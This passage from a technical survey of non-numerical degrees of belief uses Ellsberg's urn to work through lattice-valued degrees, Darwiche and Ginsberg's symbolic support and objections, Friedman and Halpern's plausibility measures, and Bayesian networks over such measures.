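The degrees can also be sets of conditions. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Its possible compositions fall into three kinds: no black balls, some of each colour, and no yellow balls. The degree of an event can then be the set of kinds under which it can happen. One can also define the event's necessity as the set of kinds under which it must happen.

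| Event | Can happen with | Must happen with |
|---|---|---|
| no ball | none | none |
| red | all three | none |
| black | some of each; no yellow | none |
| yellow | no black; some of each | none |
| red or black | all three | no yellow |
| red or yellow | all three | no black |
| black or yellow | all three | none |
| red, black or yellow | all three | all three |

Black and yellow are incomparable, since each can happen under a condition that excludes the other. Red ranks above both, whereas the unanimity rule left red and black unranked. The degrees in the table show only whether an event can happen under a given composition, not how probable it is. Red can happen whenever black can, and also when there are no black balls, so it ranks above black even though there might be 60 black balls to 30 red ones.

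Of the 28 pairs of events, the "can happen" column leaves only black and yellow unranked, while the unanimity rule leaves eight pairs unranked. But the unanimity rule gives no ties, and the column gives ten, because five events have the degree 1. Red ties with "black or yellow", although "black or yellow" is twice as probable under every composition. Using all 61 compositions instead of three kinds would give the same ranking, because black could then happen under all compositions but one, yellow under all but a different one, and red under all of them.

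The degrees that represent a set of distributions also form a lattice. They are functions of the unknown probability p of black, and the join of two functions takes the larger value at each p. But the degree of a union of disjoint events is the sum of their degrees, not the join. Black has degree p and yellow has 2/3 − p, so their sum is always 2/3, while their join falls to 1/3 when p is 1/3. Degrees can therefore belong to a lattice without unions being joins, and the use of joins, not the lattice itself, puts red above black.

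The test that separates gaps from ties detects a gap when a small improvement to one event fails to put it ahead of the other, but the improvement may succeed even if there was a gap. If we add one black ball to the urn, black can happen under every condition and now ranks above yellow, but this doesn't show that they were tied before. Adding a million red balls changes nothing, while adding one black ball is a large improvement on this scale because it turns a colour that might be absent into one that is certainly present.

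### What a join cannot count

The join of any degree with itself is the same degree. So if each ticket in a 1,000-ticket lottery is fully possible, a person who uses joins gives "this ticket will win" the same degree as "one of these 999 tickets will win". In the urn, 30 red balls give drawing red the same degree as one red ball would.

Joins also violate one direction of de Finetti's additivity axiom. If A ranks at least as high as B, then "A or C" ranks at least as high as "B or C". The converse fails because a strict ranking can become a tie. For example, red ranks above black, but "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" both have degree 1.

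The join rule does have an advantage over the sum rule in probability, because it also applies to events that can both occur. Adding their probabilities would count the overlap twice. For example, the degree of "red or black, or black or yellow" is the join of the degrees of "red or black" and "black or yellow", although black belongs to both. This is useful when degrees are sets of sources, because a witness who supports two parts of a story appears only once in the combined set.

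Joins also loosen the connection between an event and its complement. One of the two must happen, so their degrees must have the join 1. Probability makes a similar demand, that the two numbers add up to 1, and exactly one number satisfies it. Several degrees may satisfy the demand for a join:

- On the scale from 0 to 1, if A has a degree below 1, "not A" must have degree 1. If A has degree 1, "not A" can have any degree.
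- In the lattice {0, a, b, 1}, if A has degree a, "not A" can have b or 1.

This is why joins fall outside theorems such as Cox's, which assume that the degree of A determines that of "not A".

It does so if each condition settles whether A is true. The degrees of A and "not A" then have nothing in common, so their meet is 0 and their join is 1. For example, the negation of the proposition that the urn holds no black balls has the two other kinds of composition as its degree. If the lattice is distributive, meaning that joins and meets combine as unions and intersections of sets do, each degree has at most one complement in this sense. In other lattices it may have several. For example, if a lattice has three elements between 0 and 1, any two of which have the join 1 and the meet 0, the negation of an event with one of these degrees could have either of the other two.

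### Conditioning and independence

De Cooman keeps the form of the product rule for probabilities but replaces multiplication by an operation T, so that

degree of "A and B" = T(degree of B, degree of A given B).

The result of T must not depend on the order or grouping of its arguments, must never get smaller when the arguments get larger, and must equal the other argument when one argument is 1. On the scale from 0 to 1, multiplication and taking the smaller of two numbers both satisfy these conditions, as does the meet in any lattice.

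A conditional degree is a solution of the equation, which may have more than one. In the example of the lift and the train, let T be the smaller of two numbers. A broken lift has possibility 0.3, a late train 0.5, and both together 0.3. A broken lift given a late train must then have possibility 0.3, because that is the only number that gives 0.3 when T combines it with 0.5. But a late train given a broken lift can have any possibility from 0.3 to 1, because the smaller of 0.3 and any number in that range is 0.3. The usual choice is the largest solution, here 1.

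Various definitions of independence run into trouble here, as Vejnarová (1999) explains in *Conditional Independence Relations in Possibility Theory*. Ellen Hisdal counted A as independent of B if learning B leaves the degree of A unchanged. With the largest solution, learning that the train is late leaves the degree of "the lift is broken" at 0.3, but learning that the lift is broken raises the degree of "the train is late" from 0.5 to 1. The lift is then independent of the train, but not the other way round. Requiring independence in both directions is so strict that one of the two variables must have all its values fully possible.

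De Cooman avoids this by treating two conditional degrees as the same if they make no difference to the equation. Since the smaller of 0.3 and 0.5 is the same as the smaller of 0.3 and 1, raising the late train from 0.5 to 1 doesn't count as a change. He defines A and B as independent if four equations hold:

- degree of "A and B" = T(degree of A, degree of B)
- degree of "A and not B" = T(degree of A, degree of "not B")
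- degree of "not A and B" = T(degree of "not A", degree of B)
- degree of "neither" = T(degree of "not A", degree of "not B")

The lift and the train satisfy all four if T takes the smaller number, but not if T is multiplication, since 0.3 times 0.5 is 0.15, not 0.3. So independence depends on T as well as on the person's judgements.

In probability theory, the first equation implies the others by subtraction. Joins cannot be subtracted, and the first equation alone is too weak. Suppose two lamps share a switch, so they are either both on or both off, and each case is fully possible. "Both on", "first on" and "second on" all have degree 1, so the first equation holds. But "first on, second off" has degree 0, and the second equation requires 1.

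The definitions also work for the urn with its three kinds of composition, where T is set intersection. Suppose someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. Drawing black first is possible if the urn has some of each color or no yellow, and drawing yellow second is possible if it has some of each or no black. Drawing black and then yellow is possible only if the urn has some of each, so its set of compositions is the intersection of the other two. The other three equations also hold, so the two events are independent.

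This may seem wrong, because a black ball shows that the urn isn't free of black balls. The conditional degree of yellow given a black first ball must satisfy

{some of each} = {some of each, no yellow} ∩ X.

X can be "some of each" alone or "no black, some of each". The larger solution is yellow's earlier degree, and it still includes "no black", which the first draw excluded. De Cooman's theory treats the two solutions as equivalent because they differ only in that excluded composition. Independence here means that neither draw affects the other once the composition is given, whereas a person who assigned a probability to each composition would also learn about the composition from the first draw.

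### Symbolic degrees of support

Adnan Darwiche and Matthew Ginsberg, two computer scientists then at Stanford, began with neither a lattice nor a join. They wanted to keep Bayesian reasoning without the numbers. The AI researcher Jon Doyle had observed that experts will readily state rules but are reluctant to attach grades of certainty to them, that their numbers change from day to day, and that changing the numbers by up to 30% usually makes no difference to a system's performance. Darwiche and Ginsberg (1992), in *A Symbolic Generalization of Probability Theory*, let a state of belief assign "degrees of support" of any kind to sentences, and asked what makes such an assignment coherent. They proposed, in essence, four conditions:

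1. Equivalent sentences have the same support.
2. Every contradiction has the same support, and every tautology has the same support, which differs from that of contradictions.
3. The support for "A implies B" depends only on the support for "not A" and the support for "A and B".
4. If A implies B, B implies C, and A and C have the same support, then B has that support too.

"A implies B" is true in exactly two mutually exclusive cases, when A is false and when A and B are both true. The third condition therefore means that the support for two exclusive alternatives together depends only on the support for each. Friedman and Halpern call such measures decomposable. The lower probabilities in the urn violate this condition, because black and yellow have 0 each and 2/3 together, while the empty event and black have 0 each and 0 together. Darwiche and Ginsberg acknowledge that Dempster-Shafer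 belief functions, which behave like lower probabilities, don't fit their framework.

Darwiche and Ginsberg proved from the four conditions that there must be an operation ⊕ that combines the supports of exclusive sentences, as addition does for probabilities. This operation determines the ranking of supports, in which a is less than or equal to b if a ⊕ c = b for some support c. They proved that this ranking is always a partial order, but it is not guaranteed to be total.

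For conditioning they added six more conditions. For example, accepting a sentence that was already accepted changes nothing, and accepting "A or B" never lowers the support for A. Another condition makes irrelevance mutual. If learning B leaves the support for A unchanged, learning A must leave the support for B unchanged. Together the conditions imply that the support for A given B can be calculated from a, the support for "A and B", and b, the support for B. Four of the systems that meet all the conditions are:

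| System | Degrees of support | Exclusive alternatives | A given B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | impossible, possible | the greater | the lesser of a and b |
| Probability | numbers from 0 to 1 | a + b | a/b |
| Ranks | 0, 1, 2 and so on to infinity | the smaller number | a − b |
| Objections | sentences | "a and b" | "a and not b" |

A rank measures how surprising something would be, so a smaller number means more support. Ranks belong to a form of logic in which new information can overturn conclusions.

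Possibility degrees from 0 to 1 meet the conditions if conditioning uses division. They do not if it uses the minimum, because irrelevance is not mutual in the example of the lift and the train. De Cooman made irrelevance mutual by treating different degrees as equivalent, but Darwiche and Ginsberg require the degrees to be equal.

The mathematician George Pólya described patterns of plausible reasoning, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl took them, along with other patterns, as evidence that probability was indispensable. In one, verifying a consequence of a conjecture makes the conjecture more credible. Darwiche and Ginsberg proved that this holds for all their systems, unless the conjecture was already rejected or the consequence already had full support. They report that four of Pólya's five patterns hold in general, so at least those four don't require numbers. They were unsure about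 the fifth, in which a circumstance merely becomes more credible if the conjecture is true.

### Objections as degrees of support

In the last row of the table, the support for a sentence is another sentence, called here the objection, which states the reason for doubting the first. The objection to "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies" might be "Tweety is wingless". A sentence has full support if its objection is a contradiction, since the objection can't be true, and is rejected if its objection is a tautology.

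An objection to "A or B" must count against both A and B, so it is the conjunction of the objections to each. In Darwiche and Ginsberg's example, the objection to "Tweety is a bird and flies" is "wingless", and the objection to "Tweety is not a bird" is "has feathers". "If Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies" is true exactly when one of those two sentences is true, so the objection to it is "wingless and has feathers".

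One sentence has at least as much support as another if its objection implies the other's, because its objection then holds in no more circumstances than the other's. The ordering by support is therefore the reverse of the ordering of the urn's conditions. If neither objection implies the other, the two sentences are incomparable. The objection to black is "the urn holds no black balls", and the objection to yellow is "the urn holds no yellow balls". Neither implies the other, so black and yellow are incomparable. There is no objection to red. An objection to "black or yellow" would require the urn to contain neither colour, which the rules exclude, so "black or yellow" has full support.

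The conditional degrees also match. Given B, the objection to A is the objection to "A and B" minus the objection to B, which gives the same answer as the largest solution in de Cooman's equation. In the earlier equation for black followed by yellow, for example, taking away the objection "no black balls" leaves "no yellow balls" as the only objection to yellow on the second draw. The only exception is a sentence that B rules out, which Darwiche and Ginsberg always reject.

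Darwiche (2013), in *Objection-Based Causal Networks*, distinguishes support from belief because support for a sentence doesn't determine support for its negation. A person believes A at least as strongly as B if the objection to A implies the objection to B, and the objection to "not B" implies the objection to "not A". He defines ignorance about A as the circumstances in which there is no objection to either A or "not A". Ignorance is greatest when there is no objection to either in any circumstances. It is least when the two objections are negations of each other, in which case the support for A determines the support for "not A".

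### A network of three sentences

Darwiche used objections to build causal networks, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. In a probabilistic network, an expert gives each effect a probability for every combination of its direct causes, such as 0.85 for wet shoes given wet grass. In Darwiche's networks, the expert instead lists objections that would stop the causes from producing the effect, such as "I did not step on the grass".

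His example has five sentences. A simpler version has three, with rain making the grass wet and wet grass making a walker's shoes wet. We assume that nothing else wets the grass or the shoes.

| Sentence | Given | Objection to it | Objection to its negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| it rained | | none | none |
| wet grass | rain | the grass was covered | the grass was uncovered |
| wet grass | no rain | always holds | none |
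| wet shoes | wet grass | the walker kept off the grass | the walker stepped on it |
| wet shoes | dry grass | always holds | none |

The objection to "A and B" is the objection to A or the objection to B given A. Rain, wet grass and wet shoes together therefore have the objection "the grass was covered or the walker kept off it". Of the eight combinations, four are impossible, such as wet grass without rain. The other four are:

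| Rain | Grass | Shoes | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | wet | wet | covered, or the walker kept off |
| yes | wet | dry | covered, or the walker stepped on it |
| yes | dry | dry | uncovered |
| no | dry | dry | none |

The objection to a single sentence is the conjunction ("and") of the objections to all the combinations in which the sentence is true. Only the first row has wet shoes, so the objection to wet shoes is "covered, or the walker kept off". For rain, the first three objections cannot all be true, so rain has no objection, which is the right result.

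Now suppose we observe that the shoes are dry. There was no objection to dry shoes, so nothing needs subtracting. The second and third rows have both rain and dry shoes, and their combined objection is "the grass was uncovered and the walker stepped on it". This is now the objection to rain, which had none before. There is still no objection to a dry day. So if the walker remembers crossing uncovered grass, it did not rain.

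If the shoes are wet instead, the objection to a dry day always holds, so the network accepts that it rained. If we observe only that the grass is wet, the objection to wet shoes shrinks from "covered, or the walker kept off" to "uncovered, and the walker kept off". Wet shoes imply wet grass here, so this change follows Pólya's pattern. Learning that it rained leaves the support for wet shoes unchanged, because rain already had full support.

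The objection in the last example includes "uncovered", although the table of inputs gave only "the walker kept off the grass". This is because the objections that remain after one accepts a sentence must be compatible with it, and wet grass implies that nobody covered it. Darwiche warns that people forget this. For example, someone might say that winglessness is an objection to Tweety's being a bird and that abnormality is an objection to a bird's flying. These statements conflict, because something can be both abnormal and wingless. One can fix this by reading the second objection as "abnormal, and not wingless".

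A network saves work only when there are more sentences. With five sentences, Darwiche needs 20 objections instead of one for each of the 32 combinations of truth values. As with probabilities, the saving depends on irrelevance. For example, once one knows that the grass is wet, learning why doesn't affect the support for wet shoes.

Objections are easier to give than probabilities, and a reader can check them. But a sentence doesn't show how likely it is to be true, so "A meteorite hit the lawn" and "the walker wore sandals" are equally good objections. If the grass is covered on one day in ten and the walker keeps off it on half of all days, independently of each other and of the weather, the shoes get wet on 45% of rainy days. The network provides the formula for this calculation but not the two numbers. Without them, it can still rank wet grass above wet shoes, given rain, because every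 objection to the first is also an objection to the second. It can't rank two events whose objections are unrelated, even if one objection hardly ever applies.

An assumption-based truth maintenance system is a program that records the sets of assumptions under which each sentence follows. Darwiche and Ginsberg point out that the objection to a sentence is such a record for the sentence's negation.

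### Six-part values

In objection calculus, no circumstance can contain an objection both to a sentence and to its negation. Real sources do conflict. Nuel Belnap and Michael Dunn developed a logic for a computer that receives reports from several sources, in which a sentence can be true, false, both or neither, depending on what the sources report. Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello (2026), in *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities*, start from a logic that adds two more values, for sentences that are reliably true or reliably false. "Reliable" here means that the person is unwilling to revise the opinion. The six values form a lattice:

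```
        reliably true
              |
            true
           /    \
        both    neither
           \    /
            false
              |
        reliably false
```

Each state gives a sentence one of six values: reliable belief, belief, conflict, disbelief, reliable disbelief or uncertainty. The degree of belief in the sentence is a list of the probabilities of these six values, which add up to 1.

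Borja Macías and colleagues illustrate the six parts with belief in God among the residents of a country. Suppose that 30% are certain that God exists and 20% believe it with some doubt. Another 15% have reasons on both sides, 15% disbelieve with some doubt, 10% are certain that God does not exist, and 10% have no reasons either way. Then 30 + 20 + 15, or 65%, have reasons for belief, and 15 + 15 + 10, or 40%, have reasons against. These add up to 105% because the 15% with conflicting reasons count on both sides and the 10% with none count on neither. In this system, a sentence's single probability doesn't determine that of its negation, but its six-part value does, because negation only swaps belief with disbelief.

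The truth values are partially ordered, but the axioms for six-part probabilities compare only the sum of a list's first three parts, which is 65% in the example. If A implies B, this sum must be at least as large for B as for A. The sum is a single number, so it can be used to compare any two sentences. It also counts conflict as support. A sentence that is "both" in every state has the sum 1, and one that is "neither" in every state has the sum 0, although "both" and "neither" are incomparable in the lattice.

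One could define an order on the lists that respects the lattice. A group of truth values is upward-closed if it includes every value that ranks above any of its members, as "both, true, reliably true" does. One list would then rank at least as high as another if it gives every upward-closed group at least as much probability. Under this order, a sentence certain to be "both" and one certain to be "neither" are incomparable, because the first is more likely to have a value in "both, true, reliably true" and the second is more likely to have one in "neither, true, reliably true".

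## Friedman and Halpern's plausibility measures

The degrees of belief described so far are numbers, pairs of numbers, functions, elements of a lattice and sentences. In 1995 Friedman and Halpern, in *Plausibility Measures*, proposed a definition that covers most of these. They then asked what else is needed to combine degrees of belief, update them on evidence, or use them in a network of causes and effects.

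### The definition

A plausibility measure, written Pl, gives each event a value from a set D. The elements of D can be anything, as long as they form a partial order with a lowest element ⊥ (bottom) and a highest element ⊤ (top). The measure obeys three rules:

1. The empty event has the value ⊥.
2. The event that contains every state has the value ⊤.
3. If B contains A, then Pl(A) ≤ Pl(B).

In the urn, the third rule ranks the 19 pairs in which one event contains the other and leaves the other nine open. One can use each event as its own value and rank the values by containment, which leaves all nine pairs unranked, including red and "black or yellow".

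The third rule excludes some quantities that do not measure belief. One of Friedman and Halpern's examples is how happy a person would be to learn only that the true state belongs to A. Someone may be happier to learn that she has won first prize than to learn that she has won first or second prize, although the latter event contains the former. Another example is how desirable it is to have to choose from a set of options, because people sometimes prefer fewer options.

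### What it covers

Probability, possibility and necessity all fit the definition, with the numbers from 0 to 1 as values. Ranks, which measure surprise, fit it if smaller numbers count as higher values, so that infinity is the bottom and 0 is the top. A complete ranking of events, such as de Finetti's, fits it with each event's position in the ranking as its value.

The definition also covers belief functions, which come from the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence. A person with a belief function divides a total belief of 1 among sets of states and need not divide a set's portion among the states in it. For the urn, the person might give 1/3 to {red} and 2/3 to {black, yellow}. The belief in an event is the sum of the portions given to sets inside it, so it is 0 for black, 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or black". These are the lower probabilities from the first table. Dempster-Shafer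 theory also has a "plausibility function", which is 1 minus the belief in an event's complement. It is one example of a plausibility measure, but the two terms are otherwise unrelated.

Others had reached definitions similar to Friedman and Halpern's. Siegfried Weber's uncertainty measures of 1991 are slightly more general, because they apply to more than sets of states. Greco's L-fuzzy measures are slightly less general, because their values must form a complete lattice. That restriction matters little for ranking events, since adding elements can turn any partial order into a complete lattice without changing how the original elements rank.

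### Decomposable measures

Nothing in the three rules connects the value of "black or yellow" with the values of black and yellow, except that it can't be lower than either. Friedman and Halpern call a measure decomposable if it meets a further condition:

If A and B are disjoint, A′ and B′ are disjoint, Pl(A) ≤ Pl(A′) and Pl(B) ≤ Pl(B′), then Pl(A or B) ≤ Pl(A′ or B′).

Koopman proved this rule for his comparisons. Darwiche and Ginsberg's third condition is the weaker version with "=" in place of "≤".

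Friedman and Halpern proved that a measure is decomposable exactly when there is an operation ⊕ on its values such that Pl(A or B) = Pl(A) ⊕ Pl(B) for all disjoint A and B, and ⊕ behaves like addition in three ways: the order of the two values doesn't matter, increasing either value never decreases the result, and adding ⊥ changes nothing. The value of a ⊕ b is the value of the union of any two disjoint events with the values a and b. The choice of events doesn't matter, because decomposability makes the union of any such pair at least as plausible as the union of any other.

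The associativity equation (a ⊕ b) ⊕ c = a ⊕ (b ⊕ c) holds when a, b and c are the values of three pairwise disjoint events, because both sides are then the value of the union of all three. But there may be no such events. The values a and b may belong to one pair of disjoint events and b and c to a different pair, and the two sides then come from unrelated unions. Friedman and Halpern found an example in which the two sides differ. Fine, and later Darwiche and Ginsberg, had claimed that ⊕ must be associative because unions can be grouped in any way. The example shows that this argument fails, but it doesn't meet all of Fine's assumptions, so whether his operation must be associative remained open.

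Lower probabilities in the urn violate even the weaker version, because black and yellow each have lower probability 0 but together have 2/3. In any decomposable measure, the union of two disjoint events with value ⊥ also has value ⊥, because replacing one of them with the empty event doesn't change the value of the union. This excludes belief functions and also necessity, since someone who knows nothing about the weather gives necessity 0 to rain and to no rain, but 1 to "rain or no rain".

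Upper probabilities fail for a different reason. Red has a lower upper probability than yellow (1/3 against 2/3), so "red or black" should not rank above "yellow or black". But "red or black" has an upper probability of 1, while "yellow or black" has 2/3.

The popular choices in Ellsberg's bets violate decomposability as well as additivity, so anyone who defends them as a ranking of beliefs has to give up ⊕.

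### From states to events

It is often easier to rank single states than all the events formed from them. Friedman and Halpern proved that any assignment of partially ordered values to states extends to a decomposable measure on events, with an associative ⊕. One of these extensions, the minimal one, makes only the comparisons that every decomposable extension makes.

If no state has the value ⊤ or ⊥, the minimal extension follows the pairing rule from the airport example, which uses each state as a partner at most once. Every decomposable extension makes the comparisons this rule gives, because decomposability lets us add the pairs one at a time. The minimal extension makes no others, because the pairing rule is itself decomposable. The unanimity rule therefore gives the same answers as the minimal extension when a person has compared only single states.

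Darwiche and Ginsberg's theory can't start from a ranking of states, because it derives the ranking from ⊕. Suppose there are only two states, a and b, and a person thinks a is more plausible. In their theory, a ranks above b only if a's support is the sum of b's support and some other support. No event in this example has the other support needed, so their construction leaves the two states unranked.

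### Functions as values

A set of distributions gives a decomposable measure if the measure keeps all the information in the set. In *Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks* (2001), Halpern defines an event's value as the function that gives its probability under each distribution (p for black, for example) and ranks these functions by the unanimity rule. The bottom is the function that is 0 everywhere, the top is the one that is 1 everywhere, and ⊕ adds two functions separately for each distribution.

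Pairs of lower and upper probabilities have no such operation, as adding a fair coin toss to the urn example shows. As before, p is the probability of black.

| Event | Lower and upper | Function |
|---|---|---|
| heads and black | 0 and 1/3 | p/2 |
| heads and yellow | 0 and 1/3 | 1/3 − p/2 |
| tails and black | 0 and 1/3 | p/2 |
| heads and not red | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 and 2/3 | p |

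The first three events have the same pair of numbers, but the union of the first two ("heads and not red") has a different pair from the union of the first and third ("black"). In both cases, the functions for the two events add up to the function for their union.

Halpern also calls the ranking that compares one event's lower probability with the other's upper probability a plausibility measure. It isn't one, because it breaks the third rule, which requires "red or black" to rank at least as high as black. A ranking that compares lower with lower and upper with upper satisfies the rule.

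Two events can also have the same pair even though one is less probable than the other under some distributions and never more probable. Suppose someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. "The first ball is black" has probability p. "The first ball is black and the second is not yellow" has probability p × (1/3 + p), which is 0 when p is 0 and 2/3 when p is 2/3. Both events therefore have the pair (0, 2/3). But the second event is less probable for every mixture that contains both black and yellow balls, so the functions rank it lower.

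Halpern does not require the set of probability distributions to include averages of its members. Adding averages never changes how the unanimity rule ranks events, but it can remove an independence that the person knows about. For example, suppose an urn of 90 balls has either no black balls or 60, and draws are independent in either case. Two draws are both black with probability 0 in the first case and 4/9 in the second. The average of the two distributions gives each draw a 1/3 probability of being black, but gives two black draws a probability of 2/9 instead of 1/9, so the draws are not independent under the average.

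### Conditional plausibility

Halpern writes Pl(A | B) for the plausibility of A given B. For each condition B, the values Pl(A | B) must form a plausibility measure, and Pl(A | B) must equal Pl(A and B | B), since only the states in B matter given B. One must also specify which events can serve as conditions. If B is a condition and Pl(A | B) is not ⊥, then "A and B" must also be a condition.

These rules do not connect a person's beliefs under different conditions. A natural way to connect them is to require that learning B eliminate the states outside B without changing the ranking of the events inside B. Halpern calls measures with this property coherent.

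Lower probability can violate it. Halpern's example has three states, a, b and c, and two distributions. The first assigns probability 1 to c, and the second assigns 2/3 to a and 1/3 to b. Both a and b have lower probability 0, so they tie. The person then learns that c does not obtain. Only the second distribution allows for this, so a now ranks above b, even though nothing the person learned distinguishes them. If the values are functions from distributions to probabilities, a already ranked above b, because its probability was the same under the first distribution and higher under the second.

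When a distribution gives the condition probability 0, Halpern keeps the distribution but marks the function's value as undefined for it. For example, given that the first ball drawn was black, the probability that the second is yellow is still 2/3 − p for each mixture with black balls, but undefined for the mixture without them.

Conditional measures become useful for calculation when they have both an addition and a multiplication. Halpern calls a conditional measure algebraic if it has operations ⊕ and ⊗ such that:

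1. Pl(A or B | C) = Pl(A | C) ⊕ Pl(B | C) for disjoint A and B.
2. Pl(A and B | C) = Pl(A | B and C) ⊗ Pl(B | C).
3. Multiplying a sum gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding.
4. If a ⊗ c ≤ b ⊗ c and c is not ⊥, then a ≤ b.

The third and fourth conditions only have to hold for values that can occur together in the equations above. Without this restriction, possibility would fail the fourth condition when ⊗ takes the smaller of two numbers, since combining 0.3 with either 1 or 0.5 gives 0.3. But in the example of the train and the lift, 0.5 never occurs as a possibility conditional on an event of possibility 0.3, because a conditional possibility, as usually defined, is either smaller than the possibility of the condition or equal to 1.

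Probability, ranks, possibility (with either multiplication or the minimum) and function-valued sets of distributions are algebraic, but lower probability is not, because it has no ⊕.

### Independence

Halpern defines A and B as independent if learning either leaves the value of the other unchanged. Requiring this in both directions resolves a difficulty with possibility, where the broken lift was independent of the late train but not the reverse. By Halpern's definition they are not independent. They still satisfy the equation Pl(A and B) = Pl(A) ⊗ Pl(B), because the smaller of 0.3 and 0.5 is 0.3. Independence implies this equation in every algebraic measure, but the converse does not hold.

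For sets of distributions, unrelated events can fail the definition of independence if one distribution gives an event probability 0. Suppose a coin is tossed separately from the draw from the urn. The unconditional probability of heads is 1/2 for every mixture. Given that the ball is black, it is still 1/2 for every mixture that contains black balls, but it is undefined for the mixture that contains none. The two functions differ, so heads and black are not independent under the definition, although the coin has nothing to do with the urn. This problem does not arise if the person knows that the urn holds at least one black ball.

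The definition can also count events as independent when one is evidence about the other. Suppose the urn holds either 10 black balls or 50, and someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. Under each distribution the draws are independent and both colours are possible, so Halpern's definition makes the draws independent. Yet a black first ball suggests that there are 50 black balls. Someone who initially gave each mixture a probability of 1/2 would raise the probability of a black second ball from 1/3 to 13/27, or about 0.48. Halpern discusses a similar case, which Peter Walley, a statistician known for his theory of lower and upper probabilities, pointed out to him. He agrees that the real problem is that the representation "does not enable learning". The distributions have no weights, so conditioning each one separately cannot make one more probable relative to another.

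### A network

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run between variables without forming a loop, as in Darwiche's causal networks. A variable's parents are the variables that point directly to it, and its descendants are those that can be reached from it by following arrows. The network represents a measure if each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents.

The ball, coin and match from the dilation example form a small network. We add a lamp that is meant to light if there was a match but is wrong one time in ten. The urn holds at least one black ball.

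```
     ball       coin
        \       /
          match
            |
          lamp
```

All arrows point downwards. Each variable has a table that gives its value for each combination of its parents:

| Event | Given | Value |
|---|---|---|
| black | | p |
| heads | | 1/2 |
| match | black and heads, or neither | 1 |
| match | black or heads, but not both | 0 |
| lamp on | match | 9/10 |
| lamp on | no match | 1/10 |

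The values are functions of p, most of them constant. The value of a combination is the product of the entries for each variable. For example, "black, heads, match, lamp on" has the value p × 1/2 × 1 × 9/10 = 9p/20. Heads with the lamp on can also occur without a match, after a ball that isn't black, and that combination has the value (1 − p)/20. The two values add up to (1 + 8p)/20, which is the probability of heads with the lamp on. The lamp is on with probability 1/2 for every mixture, so the probability of heads given that the lamp is on is (1 + 8p)/10.

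With one black ball this is about 0.11, and with 60 it is about 0.63. Before anyone looked at the lamp it was 1/2 for every mixture. An unreliable report therefore also causes dilation, but it widens the range less than a reliable report, which makes the probability of heads equal to p. Heads is still more probable than tails exactly when the urn holds more than 45 black balls.

One can tell from the diagram alone that the lamp might have this effect. The test is called d-separation. It looks at every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. What a person knows blocks a path in either of two cases:

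- The path passes through a variable whose value the person knows, and the path's two arrows at that variable don't both point to it.
- Two arrows on the path point to the same variable, and the person knows neither its value nor that of any of its descendants.

Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. The only path between the ball and the coin passes through the match, and both arrows point to the match. If the person knows neither whether there was a match nor whether the lamp is on, the path is blocked, and the ball and the coin are independent. Learning either fact unblocks the path. The coin and the lamp are also connected through the match, but one arrow points to the match and the other points away from it. Once the person knows whether there was a match, the lamp provides no further information about the coin.

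If we replace the probabilities in the tables with ranks or possibilities, the ball and the coin are still independent until the person learns whether there was a match, and after a match a black ball still makes tails impossible.

### What a network requires

Halpern separated three questions about networks and proved a theorem about each.

Every algebraic conditional plausibility measure can be represented by a Bayesian network, because independence in such a measure follows four laws, called the semi-graphoid properties, which Judea Pearl had identified for probability. If X is independent of Y, then Y is independent of X. If X is independent of Y and Z together, it is independent of Y alone, and it is also independent of Y once one knows Z. If X is independent of Y, and of Z once one knows Y, then it is independent of both together. The standard method of drawing a network uses only these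 laws. One lists the variables in some order and draws arrows to each variable from a smallest group of earlier variables that makes it independent of the other earlier ones. The laws also guarantee that any two variables that are d-separated in the network are independent.

Determining a unique measure from the tables takes more. Halpern lists eight conditions on the values and the two operations. Among other things, ⊕ and ⊗ must be associative and commutative, and adding further disjoint parts must never lower a value. Halpern calls it "somewhat surprising how many assumptions are required" to reproduce arguments that are simple for probability.

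D-separation finds every independence that follows from the diagram if the set of values contains two that sum to ⊤ and can be multiplied together repeatedly, as 1/2 and 1/2 can. For any two variables that are not d-separated, one can then construct a measure that fits the diagram and in which they depend on each other.

Probability, ranks, both kinds of possibility and function-valued sets of distributions meet all these requirements. Halpern notes that the requirements are sufficient but may not be necessary.

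### Agreeing to disagree

Researchers have also used plausibility measures to examine Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two people who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things cannot "agree to disagree". If their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on, the two probabilities are equal.

Common knowledge is a demanding condition, and in 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet weakened it to common p-belief. A person p-believes an event if they give it a probability of at least p. An event is common p-belief if, roughly, everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone does, and so on. Monderer and Samet's result, as refined by Zvika Neeman in 1996, is that if two people start with the same probabilities and their new probabilities for an event are common p-belief, the new probabilities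 differ by at most 1 − p. With p = 0.9, they are within 0.1 of each other.

Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, replace the number p by a plausibility value d and ask which properties of probability the theorem needs. They find that it needs an addition ⊕ with four properties:

- c ≤ b exactly when a ⊕ c ≤ a ⊕ b.
- For every value a there is a value b such that a ⊕ b = ⊤.
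- The value of a union of disjoint events, given any condition, is the sum of their values.
- If the value of an event lies between a and b given each of several mutually exclusive conditions, it also lies between a and b given that one of them holds.

The last property resembles Koopman's axiom of Alternative Presumption. The first makes subtraction possible, because at most one value c can satisfy a ⊕ c = b, and that c can be called the difference between b and a. Possibility measures lack the first property because they combine values by taking the larger one. The larger of 1 and 0.3 is 1, and so is the larger of 1 and 0.2, so one can't recover 0.3 or 0.2 from the result.

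Pacuit and Yang trace the theorem to a simpler fact. If events A and B each have plausibility at least d given the other, then the plausibility of any third event given A differs from its plausibility given B by at most the difference between ⊤ and d. They give two sets of further assumptions under which the theorem holds. The first includes a multiplication like Halpern's ⊗. The second needs no multiplication, but it includes the condition that an event's plausibility given that one person believes it to at least degree d is comparable with its plausibility given that the other person does.

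The urn can violate this condition. Ann and Ben both know that it holds either 10 black balls or 50. Someone draws a ball and tells Ann only whether it is yellow and Ben only whether it is red. Suppose the ball is black. Ann learns that it is red or black, so she gives black a probability of 10/40 if there are 10 black balls and 50/80 if there are 50. Ben learns that it is black or yellow, so he gives black a probability of 10/60 or 50/60.

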